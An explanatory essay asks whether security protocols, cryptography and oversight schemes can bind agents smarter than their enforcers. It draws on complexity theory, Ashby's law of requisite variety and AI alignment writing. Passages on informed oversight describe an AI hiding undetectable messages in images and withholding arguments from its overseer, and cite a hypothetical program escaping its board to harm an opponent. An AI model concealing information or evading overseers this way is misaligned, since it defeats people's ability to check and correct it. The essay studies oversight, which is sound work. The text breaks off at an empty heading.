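# Can a security protocol bind agents more intelligent than its enforcers?

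## What it means to bind a more intelligent agent

A security protocol is a set of rules and checks that should hold whatever the constrained party tries. Everyday examples are customs inspections, passwords, double signatures on large payments and encrypted messages. Most protocols constrain people, or programs that people wrote, and their enforcers are about as intelligent as the people they guard against. Computer security, complexity theory and research on advanced AI all bear on whether a protocol can hold against an agent more intelligent than its designers and enforcers.

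An airport checkpoint can work even when some smugglers are cleverer than the guards. The guards only have to make hiding contraband hard enough, compared with what a smuggler would gain, that leaving it at home looks better. A cleverer smuggler may force them to add scanners and searches, but a steel blade looks the same on an X-ray however intelligent the person carrying it is. On a hopeful reading, a security protocol could bind a more intelligent agent in the same way. On a more pessimistic one, the checkpoint works because the guards know what a blade looks like and can survive their mistakes, and neither is guaranteed with a far superior opponent. Some writers conclude that an overseer has to be as intelligent as what it oversees.

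### Parties, rules and threat models

The guards stand for the overseer, the party that checks or constrains another agent. The overseer is called the verifier in work on proof systems and the judge in work on debate, where two systems argue opposite sides of a question. The traveller stands for the constrained agent, which is called a prover when it makes a claim and tries to convince the verifier of it, honestly or not. Binding an agent means making a stated property hold whatever the agent does within stated resource limits, by preventing violations, detecting them or making them unprofitable.

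The stated property, or specification, is a precise statement of what a check should establish. "No weapons on board" is too vague, so the guards work from a list of objects and quantities. A traveller carrying something dangerous that is not on the list passes without breaking any rule. Mathematical proof does not remove this problem. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), a paper on the logic of safety claims, gives four conditions under which an accepted proof of safety guarantees that the deployed system is safe. One is that the verifier accepts only genuine proofs. Another is that the mathematical definitions capture what people mean by safety, which no proof checker can settle.

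The stated resources are part of the threat model, which describes who the adversary is and what it can do, know and spend. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* defines an adversary as an entity that breaks into systems intentionally, a definition that covers groups working together and even people an organisation hires to test its own defences. A checkpoint's threat model might assume that the traveller can pack anything and study the scanner's manual but cannot bribe the guard. That last assumption is a strong one, because bribing an insider is very often the easiest way to break into a system, as the computer scientist Butler Lampson notes in *Computer Security in the Real World*.

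A more intelligent agent challenges the threat model first, because designers can list only the attacks that occur to them. Where possible, the solution is to make the security claim cover everything the agent could do, for example by requiring it to hold for "whatever message the prover sends".

The weaker party also needs a reason to believe that the protocol works. *Schneider on Security* (2007), a draft textbook, calls a system trustworthy only if it does what users expect, does nothing unexpected, and comes with "some compelling basis to believe" both. Lampson calls that basis assurance, and he thinks security usually fails there.

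### Prevention, detection and deterrence

An overseer can bind an agent by making it unable to break the rule, by ensuring that a breach would be detected, or by ensuring that the agent would not gain from one. Lampson's five defensive strategies span all three approaches. Isolation keeps everybody out, exclusion keeps out the bad actors, and restriction lets them in but stops them from doing damage. These are all forms of prevention, each more selective than the last. Recovery undoes damage after somebody has noticed it, but it helps little with secrets, since nobody can make a thief forget what he has read. Punishment works by changing what the agent expects to gain from a breach.

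On Lampson's account, an attacker weighs the gain *g* against the penalty *c* multiplied by the probability *p* of suffering it, so a violation is worthwhile when *g* > *pc*. Suppose a smuggler stands to gain $10,000 and the guards catch one attempt in twenty. A penalty above $200,000 deters him. If greater ingenuity reduces his chance of capture to one in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed $10 million. As that chance falls, the required penalty soon exceeds everything he has to lose. A penalty also deters him only if he cares about what it takes away.

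Lampson argues that most real-world security depends more on police than on locks, because perfect locks cost too much and most losses are tolerable. He makes an exception for national security, where the stakes are higher and no court can reach the attacker. An agent far more intelligent than its overseers could easily fall under this exception. Security would then have to depend much more on prevention than it does in ordinary life.

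### One answer, one run, or the whole design

However the overseer tries to bind the agent, it has to check something, and the easiest thing to check is a single output. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return each answer with a proof, called a witness, that the answer is right. One example is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. A bare "yes" or "no" gives the user no evidence that it is right. A certifying program returns the colouring itself with a "yes", and with a "no" it returns a closed loop made of an odd number of links, around which two colours cannot alternate. The user can check the witness without knowing how the program found it, or why such a loop always exists when the colouring does not.

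This lets people accept results from algorithms that they could not understand. But McConnell and colleagues say the user needs a simple checker and must also understand why the witness proves the answer. They concede that for many problems nobody yet knows a suitable witness.

An overseer can't infer from a correct answer today what the agent will do tomorrow, so the overseer may want to check the agent's behaviour over time. Computer scientists call this runtime verification, which *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines as checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A monitor reads the record so far and returns one of three verdicts: true, false or inconclusive. If the rule is "the agent never does X", the monitor can return "false" at the first X. But as long as X remains possible, the verdict on a clean record stays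 "inconclusive", however long the record is.

The overseer can't say anything about the eleventh year without verifying the agent's design, which means showing that every run the design allows obeys the rule. Leucker and Schallhart note that a monitor can work on a black box, whereas checking all possible runs requires a model of the system. They add that the model often has a huge number of states and that the real system may behave slightly differently from it.

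### A factorisation and a chess move

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave the American Mathematical Society the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, reports that he sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers without success. He then looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, *x*² − *y*², which factors into (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y*). In a popular story, he worked for "three years of Sundays" and then presented the multiplication at the blackboard without a word. The historian Leo Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, traces the story to a single, rather unreliable source. The search was long in any case, but checking the result only requires multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one, which takes 108 single-digit products and some addition.

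In this protocol, the verifier has a number *N*, and the prover claims that *N* is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The prover sends the two numbers. The verifier multiplies them and accepts if the product is *N*.

Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier. It holds here because a prover who has the factors can send them. Soundness means that no prover in a stated class can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with small probability. Here the class includes every prover, however intelligent, and the probability is zero, because no such pair of numbers exists if *N* is prime.

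Many protocols rely on random challenges from the verifier and tolerate a small chance of error. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) distinguishes a completeness error, where the verifier rejects an honest proof of a true claim, from a soundness error, where it accepts a false claim. The bound on soundness error must hold even if the prover uses the most damaging strategy. Repetition can make soundness error tiny. If a false claim passes one round with probability at most one half, it passes twenty independent rounds with probability less than one in a million.

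Even in a case this clear, the specification needs care. The multiplication shows that *N* has these two factors. Cole also believed that both factors are prime, which takes a separate argument to prove.

Suppose a grandmaster recommends a chess move to a beginner. The beginner can check that the move is legal but can't tell from the board whether it is good. A move is winning if the player has an answer to every reply, then to every reply after that, and so on until the game is won. With about thirty legal replies at each turn and one prepared answer to each, there are some 24 million lines of play after five replies. The difficulty comes from the depth of the claim rather than from chess itself, since the beginner can check a forced mate in two by going through the thirty or so replies one by one.

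The beginner could play the move and see what happens, but by then the advice has already affected the game. *Deception chess*, by the Chess.com user LordWilmgaddark, proposes a game built on this difficulty. An inexperienced player faces a medium-strength chess program with three stronger advisers, two of whom are lying to make the player lose. The game is modeled on a researcher taking advice from an AI system that may be malicious.

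Complexity theory has names for these differences. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check that quickly, even if finding the certificate takes far longer. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer when the same limit applies to its memory instead of the number of steps.

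Deciding whether a number has a factor below a given bound is an NP problem, with the factor as the certificate. Deciding who wins a game of alternating moves is a typical PSPACE problem, provided the game cannot last too long. These classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so strictly they don't apply to a single board of 64 squares. P is contained in NP, and NP is contained in PSPACE. Most researchers believe the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

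On the same scale, checking a design is harder than checking a single run. Leucker and Schallhart point out that, for one standard kind of abstract machine, deciding whether a single record fits a rule is well inside P, while deciding whether everything one machine can do fits within what another allows is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### More intelligent in what respect

The capability gap is the difference in ability between overseer and overseen on a given task. Researchers measure it in computing resources or in a rating such as Elo, the chess scale on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten of every eleven game points. The gap varies by task, since a program that beats every human at chess may be useless at reading contracts. The kinds of ability that make up the gap also matter.

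An agent's greater intelligence may consist of more computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on supervising AI systems, describes two kinds of guarantee. In a standard interactive proof, where a prover and verifier exchange messages, soundness holds even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power. With what the paper calls computational soundness, a dishonest prover's chance of success depends on how long it can run, and enough computation defeats the guarantee. Much of cryptography gives only this second kind of assurance, because it rests on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and, by assumption, infeasible to invert.

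Two agents with the same computer can still differ in how well they search. Cole factored the number by finding a better place to look, not by trying more candidates than his predecessors. An agent can use the same skill to find gaps in the program that runs a protocol. Lampson observes that systems with many happy users often contain thousands of bugs, because ordinary use reaches very few of a system's possible states, while attackers steer it towards the rest. The code that carries out a check may let a false claim through even if the mathematics is sound.

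An overseer may also lack the knowledge to judge an agent's claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one language model defend answers while another questioned it and then accepted or rejected them. A verifier near the limit of its competence can err both ways, rejecting good arguments and accepting flawed ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the difference in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers collapsed, leaving the verdicts close to chance. The paper attributes this to missing domain knowledge. Such a verifier has lost completeness as well as soundness, so making it stricter would only lead it to reject more true claims.

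Persuasion is a separate skill, and it helps a prover only when the check depends on someone's judgment. It can't change the result of a multiplication, but it may lead a human judge to accept an argument about a chess move, a medical diagnosis or the safety of a piece of software that is convincing even if it is wrong.

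## The argument that an overseer must be as intelligent as what it oversees

Persuasion can't defeat a check that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, and some people think overseers should rely only on such checks. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early ideas about digital money, took that view of advanced AI. His standard was symmetric-key cryptography, in which the same secret key scrambles and unscrambles a message. If people could secure computers against malicious software as well as they can secure a message, he wrote, "it doesn't matter how smart the software is or what goals it has".

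Wei Dai quoted the remark in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) and explained why he disagreed. ("Friendliness" here means giving an AI goals that are good for people.) Dai had once shared Szabo's hope. He began Crypto++, a popular open-source cryptography library, shortly after reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, partly to improve security against future entities like the novel's hostile superintelligence. He changed his mind for two reasons.

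One was economic. Attackers seemed to him to have the advantage in every field of security except cryptography, and he saw little sign of defenders catching up. Szabo had linked to a 2004 report on "virus safe computing" for Windows XP, yet eight years later malicious software had little trouble infecting the newest operating systems. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which exist to provide security, had contained flaws that made the machines running them vulnerable.

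Dai's other reason was the difficulty of defining "secure". Suppose a man lives in an impregnable fortress, and a hostile AI sends him a philosophical argument that is wrong but so convincing that he gives up his own goals for the AI's. The walls have held, but it is unclear whether he has kept his property. The AI might also persuade his robot servant to work for it while the robot believes it still works for him. Dai couldn't see how to define "subverted" for a person or a machine without mentioning goals. He concluded that fully solving security is not very different from building an AI with the right goals.

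In a brief reply, Szabo pointed to law as a second defence and said that goals are worth studying only in actual algorithms or clearly defined classes of them. He thought the closest thing to a goal in software engineering is the postcondition, a statement that must be true when a program finishes. For a sorting program, the postcondition is that the output contains the same items as the input, in sorted order. He imagined a world in which computers always check postconditions and other programs ignore the output of any program that violates one.

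This works for sorting, where the output can be checked in the same way whatever program produced it. It doesn't help the man in the fortress, because nobody knows how to write "he changed his mind only for good reasons" as a postcondition. Better engineering might answer Dai's economic objection, but it wouldn't answer this one.

### Wits and flaws

Dai reported that attackers usually win but said little about why. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered an explanation in 2017 in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. The philanthropist suggests that security is hard because programmers have to match wits with an adversary who may be more intelligent than they are. The professional calls this almost right. In the professional's view, it doesn't matter that the defender has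 an IQ of 140 and the attacker 160 if the system has no way of misbehaving, but such a system is much harder to build when something is searching for its flaws.

One of Yudkowsky's examples quantifies Lampson's observation that attackers steer a system into states that ordinary use rarely reaches. A program accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program do something its designers never intended. If it receives a billion random inputs per second, the first bad one will take around 10²²⁹¹ seconds to appear, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Random testing would almost certainly miss the problem, but an adversary who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input directly.

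So intelligence matters because it helps find flaws, and it doesn't help where there are none. This is compatible with both Szabo's hope and Dai's pessimism.

### The argument in four steps

The case for an equally intelligent overseer runs as follows:

1. An agent more intelligent than its overseer searches through options that the overseer cannot imagine.
2. A check covers only what its designer anticipated or what the overseer can evaluate.
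3. So some harmful option passes the check, and the agent finds it.
4. So the overseer must be as intelligent as the agent.

The traveller whose dangerous object isn't on the guards' list is a small example of this. The argument's conclusion is probably true for many kinds of oversight, but its last step doesn't follow from the others.

### Options the overseer cannot imagine

Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains this difficulty using Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves, so a weaker player can't make such predictions.

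A reader's comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that a patient person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get its exact move. This is possible in principle, but the person would have to do as much computation as Deep Blue, and with the paper would then play as well as it does.

Bill Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* studies a formal version of this contest. In each round, an evader writes down a 0 or a 1 and a predictor tries to guess it. Each side sees the other's earlier choices. For any limit on computing time, some predictor can learn to predict every evader that stays within the limit, and some evader can learn to escape every predictor that does. Hibbard calls the game an arms race in computing resources, in which a side that can simulate all possible opponents always wins. The four-step argument is right about an overseer whose safety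 depends on guessing the agent's next move, because that overseer is in this race.

A beginner playing Deep Blue can't predict its next move but can be nearly certain of losing. Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities the beginner assigns to Deep Blue's legal moves. Before every move, the beginner has exactly the same expectations about what either program will play, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests a strong idea that the beginner missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably just a bad move.

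So the beginner knows that Deep Blue reliably gets what it aims for, even though his move-by-move predictions don't include this. Such an opponent is dangerous if it aims to get past a security check. But some facts about the game hold however well the machine plays. For instance, each bishop stays on squares of the colour it started on, and a child can verify this from the rules without predicting any moves.

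Outside chess, an overseer may fail to recognise a good option even after seeing it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing people in the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. They would have understood cooling a house by running cool river water over a surface, but they would not have understood the sketch, because they lacked the physics that explains why the machine works.

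Tic-tac-toe is at the other extreme, since even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. This limit holds only while the agent is confined to the board, because the computer that plays the game is part of a more complicated world. Arbital's hypothetical example is a tic-tac-toe program that gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

A superior agent therefore has options its overseer can't imagine almost everywhere that oversight matters. Many agents that aren't superior have such options too. A program that is worse than people overall can still surprise them if it searches where they rarely look, and Arbital suggests reading most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour this way. An overseer as intelligent as the agent would also face options it hadn't imagined.

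### What a check can cover

A list of forbidden things covers only what its designer anticipated, but some checks cover more. MIRI's dialogue illustrates the difference with passwords.

Suppose a programmer worries that somebody will read the file a computer uses to recognise its users' passwords. He might put the file in a protected part of the disk, then encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else, or use seven keys in seven places. Each addition blocks an attack he has thought of. But an attacker who has obtained both the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and the other six keys are on the same disk.

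The better solution is to store only a hash of each password, which is the result of putting the password through a one-way function. When a user logs in, the computer applies the function to whatever the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who copies the whole file still has nothing that the computer will accept. This defence works however the attacker got the file, so the designer doesn't need to know the method.

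The protection doesn't cover every way of getting a password. A user may choose the word "password", or an attacker may read the password from the computer's memory just after somebody types it. So the protection covers attacks nobody imagined, but only within a stated range, which the designer has to get right.

Vinge's point applies to an agent that has to decide whether to approve the design of a more intelligent successor. As Arbital explains, the agent must decide without knowing exactly what the successor will see, think or do. In the formal theory of such agents, the successor's actions therefore appear only inside quantifiers, as in "for every action it takes, the following holds". A guarantee that holds for "whatever message the prover sends" has the same form.

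Yudkowsky also recommends whitelisting, which restricts an agent to methods its operator has approved. A blacklist allows any method the operator hasn't forbidden, including a powerful new one the agent discovers overnight. A whitelist blocks that method until the operator approves it, so the operator doesn't have to imagine it in advance.

But in the morning he has to decide whether to approve it, and he may understand it no better than the eleventh-century householder understood the sketch. With whitelisting, he no longer has to imagine the agent's options, but he does have to evaluate them. He can safely refuse everything he doesn't understand, but then he gives up much of what a more intelligent agent could do for him.

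### What the agent knew and the overseer did not

Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives examples in which an overseer can't evaluate an agent's action even though the overseer is more intelligent than the agent.

An agent A produces an action *y*, and an overseer B rewards it with a score B(*y*). The overseer wants actions with a high true value U(*y*). If B(*y*) estimates U(*y*) at least as well as A could, then A does best by choosing actions that really are good. But A may have had thoughts while choosing *y* that B never had.

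One example is a Sudoku grid with many possible solutions. A solves it and hands over part of the solution. B wants to know whether this part belongs to some complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds don't agree with A's part, so they don't settle the question. Here A can easily settle it by handing over the rest of the grid for B to check.

Now suppose that B wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages in them. A picture with a well-hidden message looks just like one without, so B has to give both the same score, and A has no reason to leave the messages out. This time A can't help by explaining itself. Someone can prove that a picture contains a message by showing how to read it, but there is no comparably short proof that a picture contains none.

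One-way functions give a cleaner version. Suppose B wants a string equal to O(*x*), where O is a one-way function and *x* begins with 111. B can't tell from the string whether such an *x* exists, but A can reveal the *x* it used, and B can check it by computing O(*x*). If B instead wants a string that was *not* made this way, A should produce one at random. A then has nothing to reveal that would prove it did so, and B can't distinguish a random string from one made from such an *x*.

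A commenter on Arbital's page points out this asymmetry and adds that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides. The commenter sees the difficulty as getting the arguments *against* an action from an agent that knows them but would rather not share them.

These examples weaken the four-step argument as much as they support it. They confirm that an overseer can't evaluate everything, but the obstacle is missing information, which greater intelligence doesn't supply, so even an overseer much more intelligent than the agent fails on the cat pictures. A much less intelligent overseer can still check the completed Sudoku.

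One proposed remedy lets B see A's thoughts as well as its action, which requires B to understand how A's mind works. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, suggests raising the penalty for concealment as the chance of detecting it falls, in line with Lampson's *g* > *pc*. This scheme assumes that some piece of advice, from a set the overseer can describe, would always expose the concealment, and that the agent correctly understands the penalties. The overseer must also estimate its chance of detecting concealment, which Saunders lists as an open problem.

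### From a gap to a breach

A gap in a check leads to harm only if it would let a harmful option through and the agent finds that option. Yudkowsky's kilobyte example shows that the rarity of harmful options does little to stop an intelligent agent from finding one. Whether any exist depends on the design.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares the task with ordinary engineering. A bridge-builder needs to find one design that stands up. A security engineer needs a claim with two parts:

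there is a design *d* such that, for every attack *a* that the opponent can think of, *a* fails against *d*.

The words "for every" make success harder to achieve and to recognise, because a design that has survived a thousand attacks may fall to the next one. The set of attacks "that the opponent can think of" also grows as the opponent becomes more intelligent. This makes a design less safe if it was safe only because nobody had thought of the right attack, but does not affect a design that no attack can break.

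Making a design more complicated is a poor way to make it secure. In 1926 the makers of Enigma, the German cipher machine, added a reflector wheel that sent each letter back through the other wheels a second time. This made the cipher more elaborate, but it also meant that no letter could encrypt to itself, which greatly helped the people who broke it. Cryptographers have learned to prefer schemes simple enough to support mathematical arguments that they should be hard to break.

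Keeping a system simple enough to secure means leaving out features. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to Yudkowsky's dialogue, the security professional says that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what the mainstream system Ubuntu does, because its developers can't review that much code with the care they require. She expects robustness to lengthen the development of a new kind of system by at least two years or 50%, whichever is less, and calls even that minimum very optimistic. These figures are a fictional expert's rough estimates, but they fit Dai's observation that defenders keep losing, since few companies will accept a tenth of the features and a later release.

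A large, complicated system will therefore probably let some harmful option pass, but a small system with a precisely stated task might not.

### Matching options or removing them

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seems to offer a mathematical reason why an overseer must match the agent. W. Ross Ashby, one of the field's founders, described a game between a disturber D and a regulator R. They have a table in front of them. D picks a row, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. Ashby required that no outcome appear twice in the same column. His law of requisite variety is then

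V(O) ≥ V(D) / V(R)

where V(D) is the number of moves open to D, V(R) the number open to R, and V(O) the number of different outcomes that R must put up with over all of D's moves.

Suppose D has nine moves and R has three. Since no column repeats an outcome, each outcome appears at most three times in the table and can cover at most three rows. R therefore can't reduce the outcomes across all nine rows to fewer than 9/3 = 3. If only one outcome is safe, D can do harm with at least six of its nine moves, and R would need nine moves to guarantee a safe outcome. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* sums this up as "only variety can destroy variety". If a more intelligent agent has more moves, its overseer apparently needs more as well.

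But R can also win by taking moves away from D. If R removes six of the nine rows, the bound falls to 3/3 = 1, and R's three moves can be enough. Similarly, an airport that allows no hand luggage doesn't need a guard who can recognise everything a clever smuggler might hide in it.

Principia Cybernetica gives the law in a form that allows for this. If one measures variety in logarithms, division becomes subtraction, and the law reads

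V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here E stands for the quantities the regulator has to protect, and K is the variety that passive protection absorbs. With eight disturbances (three bits) and two responses (one bit), at least two bits of variation, or four different outcomes, get through. A barrier that absorbs those two bits lowers the bound to zero without adding any responses. Ashby compared a tortoise's shell, which works the same way whatever bites it, with the skill of a fencer, who has to watch his opponent and answer every thrust.

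The rule that no outcome may appear twice in a column means that a single fixed response never has the same result against two different attacks. This also excludes many ordinary defences. A locked door breaks the rule, for example, because it keeps out both a thief who pushes and a thief who pulls. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as a general law may lead designers to miss effective controllers. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, a short online guide to his work, describes it as a very simple theorem of information theory with profound consequences. Both can be right, because the theorem is certain but a real defence may not meet its condition.

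The law also counts moves and ignores how well anyone chooses them. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* describes an extension by a researcher named Aulin, which adds the regulator's ignorance:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

H measures uncertainty, and H(R|D) is how uncertain R's response remains once the disturbance is known. If R doesn't know which response fits which disturbance, H(R|D) equals H(R) and the two terms cancel. A guard with nine buttons who doesn't know which to press is no better off than a guard with one. The cat picture problem is similar, because the overseer has plenty of rewards to give but can't tell which picture deserves them.

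Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a related theorem in a paper with an even more discouraging title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their setup, the regulator's action *r* and the system's state *s* together determine an outcome *z*. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(*z*) log p(*z*), which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more varied. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action from the system's state by a fixed rule, *r* = *h*(*s*). Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

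The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes produces outcome *z*₁ and sometimes *z*₂. It could shift a little probability towards whichever of the two is more common overall. This would make the outcomes more uneven and so reduce the entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. So in each state, all the actions it takes lead to the same outcome, and it can always use just one of them without becoming less optimal.

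A regulator can be a "model" in the title's sense without containing a copy of the agent's mind. The rule *h* may assign the same action to many states, or even to all of them, so a lock that always stays shut can count as a "model" of the burglar. Conant and Ashby say that other regulators may do just as well without being models, though they will be needlessly complex. Low entropy doesn't guarantee safety, since a regulator that produced the same disaster every time would be optimal by this measure. The proof also assumes that the system's statistics stay constant or change slowly, but an intelligent agent may change its behaviour as soon as it sees what the regulator does.

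### What a counterexample has to do

So an overseer as intelligent as the agent may still fail, and a less intelligent one may succeed, though that doesn't make success likely in the hardest cases. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks effective oversight of superintelligent agents will probably require safe access to superhuman cognitive labour, though not necessarily from the agents being overseen.

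Refuting the general claim requires a check that works without predicting what the agent will do or matching its abilities. The rule that a bishop stays on squares of one colour qualifies, since it binds Deep Blue as firmly as it binds a child. But the rule doesn't help the beginner avoid losing, which is what the beginner cares about. A useful counterexample must enforce a property that matters to the overseer.

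The overseer must be able to state that property precisely. Szabo's postconditions require this, but it is hard to do for Dai's fortress. The guarantee must cover every action within a stated range, including actions nobody has imagined. If the agent has information relevant to the answer, the check must either obtain it or work without it. The overseer must still have the resources to run the check as the agent improves, and the mechanism must be simple enough that its builders can reasonably expect it to have no flaws.

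Encryption looks like the best candidate. The owner of a secret key wants to keep everyone else from reading a message, and doesn't need to guess how they will try.

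## Cryptography and physical limits as constraints on any intelligence

A symmetric key is a string of secret bits, and a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker that can do no better than guess has to try about half of them, on average, to find the right one. With a billion machines that each test a billion keys per second, the average search would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ seconds. That is about 5 × 10¹² years, or nearly 400 times the age of the universe.

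An agent with a million times as many machines would still need about five million years. The owner can cancel that gain by adding twenty bits to the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys and 2²⁰ is about a million. AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, scrambles data in ten rounds with a 128-bit key and fourteen with a 256-bit key, so the longer key adds only about 40% to the owner's work per message while multiplying the attacker's search by 3.4 × 10³⁸.

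These figures are for an attacker who only guesses. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and the machines above would need six years to try half of them. A schoolchild can break it in an afternoon by counting letters, because the most common symbol in an English text probably stands for E. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify 'Master Problem' Underlying All Cryptography* describes another example, the Vigenère cipher, which mathematicians failed to break for over three centuries. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) called it "unbreakable" in 1868, five years after Friedrich Kasiski, a German infantry officer, had published a way to break it.

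A more intelligent agent would look for a shortcut, so the defender needs a reason to believe that none exists. The reason may be information-theoretic, meaning that the attacker never receives enough information to work out the secret. It may be computational, meaning that the attacker has enough information but working out the secret would take too much computation. Or it may be physical, meaning that the attack would break a law of nature.

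### Secrets the message does not contain

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a "yes" or a "no". They tossed a fair coin in private beforehand and agreed that, if it landed heads, Alice would send the opposite of her answer and Bob would reverse it. An eavesdropper who sees "yes" learns nothing about her answer, because the message could be a real "yes" after tails or a reversed "no" after heads, and the coin was equally likely to land either way. If the eavesdropper thought beforehand that Alice would answer "yes" with probability 70%, the right estimate is still 70%.

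This is a one-time pad for a message of one bit. Longer messages need one coin toss per bit. In symbols, for every message *m* and every encrypted text *c*,

P(M = *m* | C = *c*) = P(M = *m*)

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a proof in 1949 that a message encrypted with a one-time pad can't be deciphered without the pad. The proof holds however much computing power the attacker has. An agent that tried every possible pad on an encrypted page would get every possible page of that length, with no way to tell which one the sender wrote.

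But the pad must be truly random and as long as the message, and Alice and Bob have to exchange it in secret and use it only once. Shannon also proved that no cipher with perfect secrecy can have fewer keys than possible messages, so a cleverer design can't avoid the need for long keys. If Alice and Bob use a pad twice, an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted texts so that the coin tosses cancel. American codebreakers read some Soviet telegrams from the 1940s because Soviet printers had duplicated pages of the pads.

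The pad also guarantees only secrecy. Someone who intercepts Alice's encrypted "yes" can alter it, without being able to read it, so that Bob decodes "no". Other one-time methods detect tampering, even by an attacker with unlimited computing power, but they use up more shared random bits.

Secret sharing gives the same kind of guarantee about a group of people. In Adi Shamir's 1979 method, the owner hides the secret in a line or curve and gives each holder one point on it. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, calculates 7 + 3*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, and takes the remainder when each result is divided by 11. The three shares are 10, 2 and 5.

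The first holder knows that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. Exactly one slope fits each possible secret from 0 to 10, so this share doesn't rule any of them out. Any two holders can work out the line and find the secret, 7. By using a curve instead of a line, the owner can require three or even thirty holders. An agent can't recover the secret from too few shares, however intelligent it is, but it may be able to obtain more, for example by persuading the people who have them.

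### Functions that nobody knows how to reverse

Most people can't exchange a one-time pad in advance with every website they use, so nearly all everyday cryptography gives only a computational guarantee. It relies on one-way functions. Multiplying primes is a leading candidate, because undoing it means factoring the product. RSA, a widely used encryption method, uses primes about 300 digits long. A computer can multiply two of these almost instantly, but finding them from their product would take many trillions of years, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*.

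The formal definition has two parts. A function *f* is one-way if an efficient program can compute *f*(*x*) from *x*, and if for every efficient program *A* and every polynomial *p*,

Pr[ *f*(*A*(*f*(*x*))) = *f*(*x*) ] < 1/*p*(*n*)

once the length *n* of the random input *x* is large enough. "Efficient" puts the same limit on the number of steps as the definition of P. The formula says that *A* almost never finds an input that would produce the output it was given. The words "every efficient program" cover programs that only a superior intelligence would think of writing.

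A one-way function is enough to build a cipher. Cryptographers use it to stretch a short key into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from random bits, and then use the string as a pad. The security proof shows how to turn any efficient program that breaks the cipher into one that inverts the function, so the designer only has to be right that the function is hard to invert.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Inverting a function that is easy to compute means searching for an input that can be checked quickly, so if P equals NP, the search is always easy and one-way functions don't exist. A proof that they exist would therefore settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't be enough, because it would only show that some cases are hard, and a cipher needs randomly chosen cases to be hard almost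 every time.

Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass of Cornell reduced the question of whether one-way functions exist to an older problem, estimating a string's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length of the shortest reasonably fast program that prints the string. The string "99999999999999999999" has a short description, "20 nines", while a typical random string has none shorter than itself. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if this length is hard to estimate for many strings. Pass told Quanta Magazine it would be "bye-bye to cryptography" if an efficient program could estimate it for most strings, because one-way functions would then not exist.

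Whether a function is one-way doesn't depend on who is attacking. A very intelligent agent might discover that a function we trusted is easy to invert, but if a function really is one-way, no agent can invert it efficiently.

### What Szabo's claim needs

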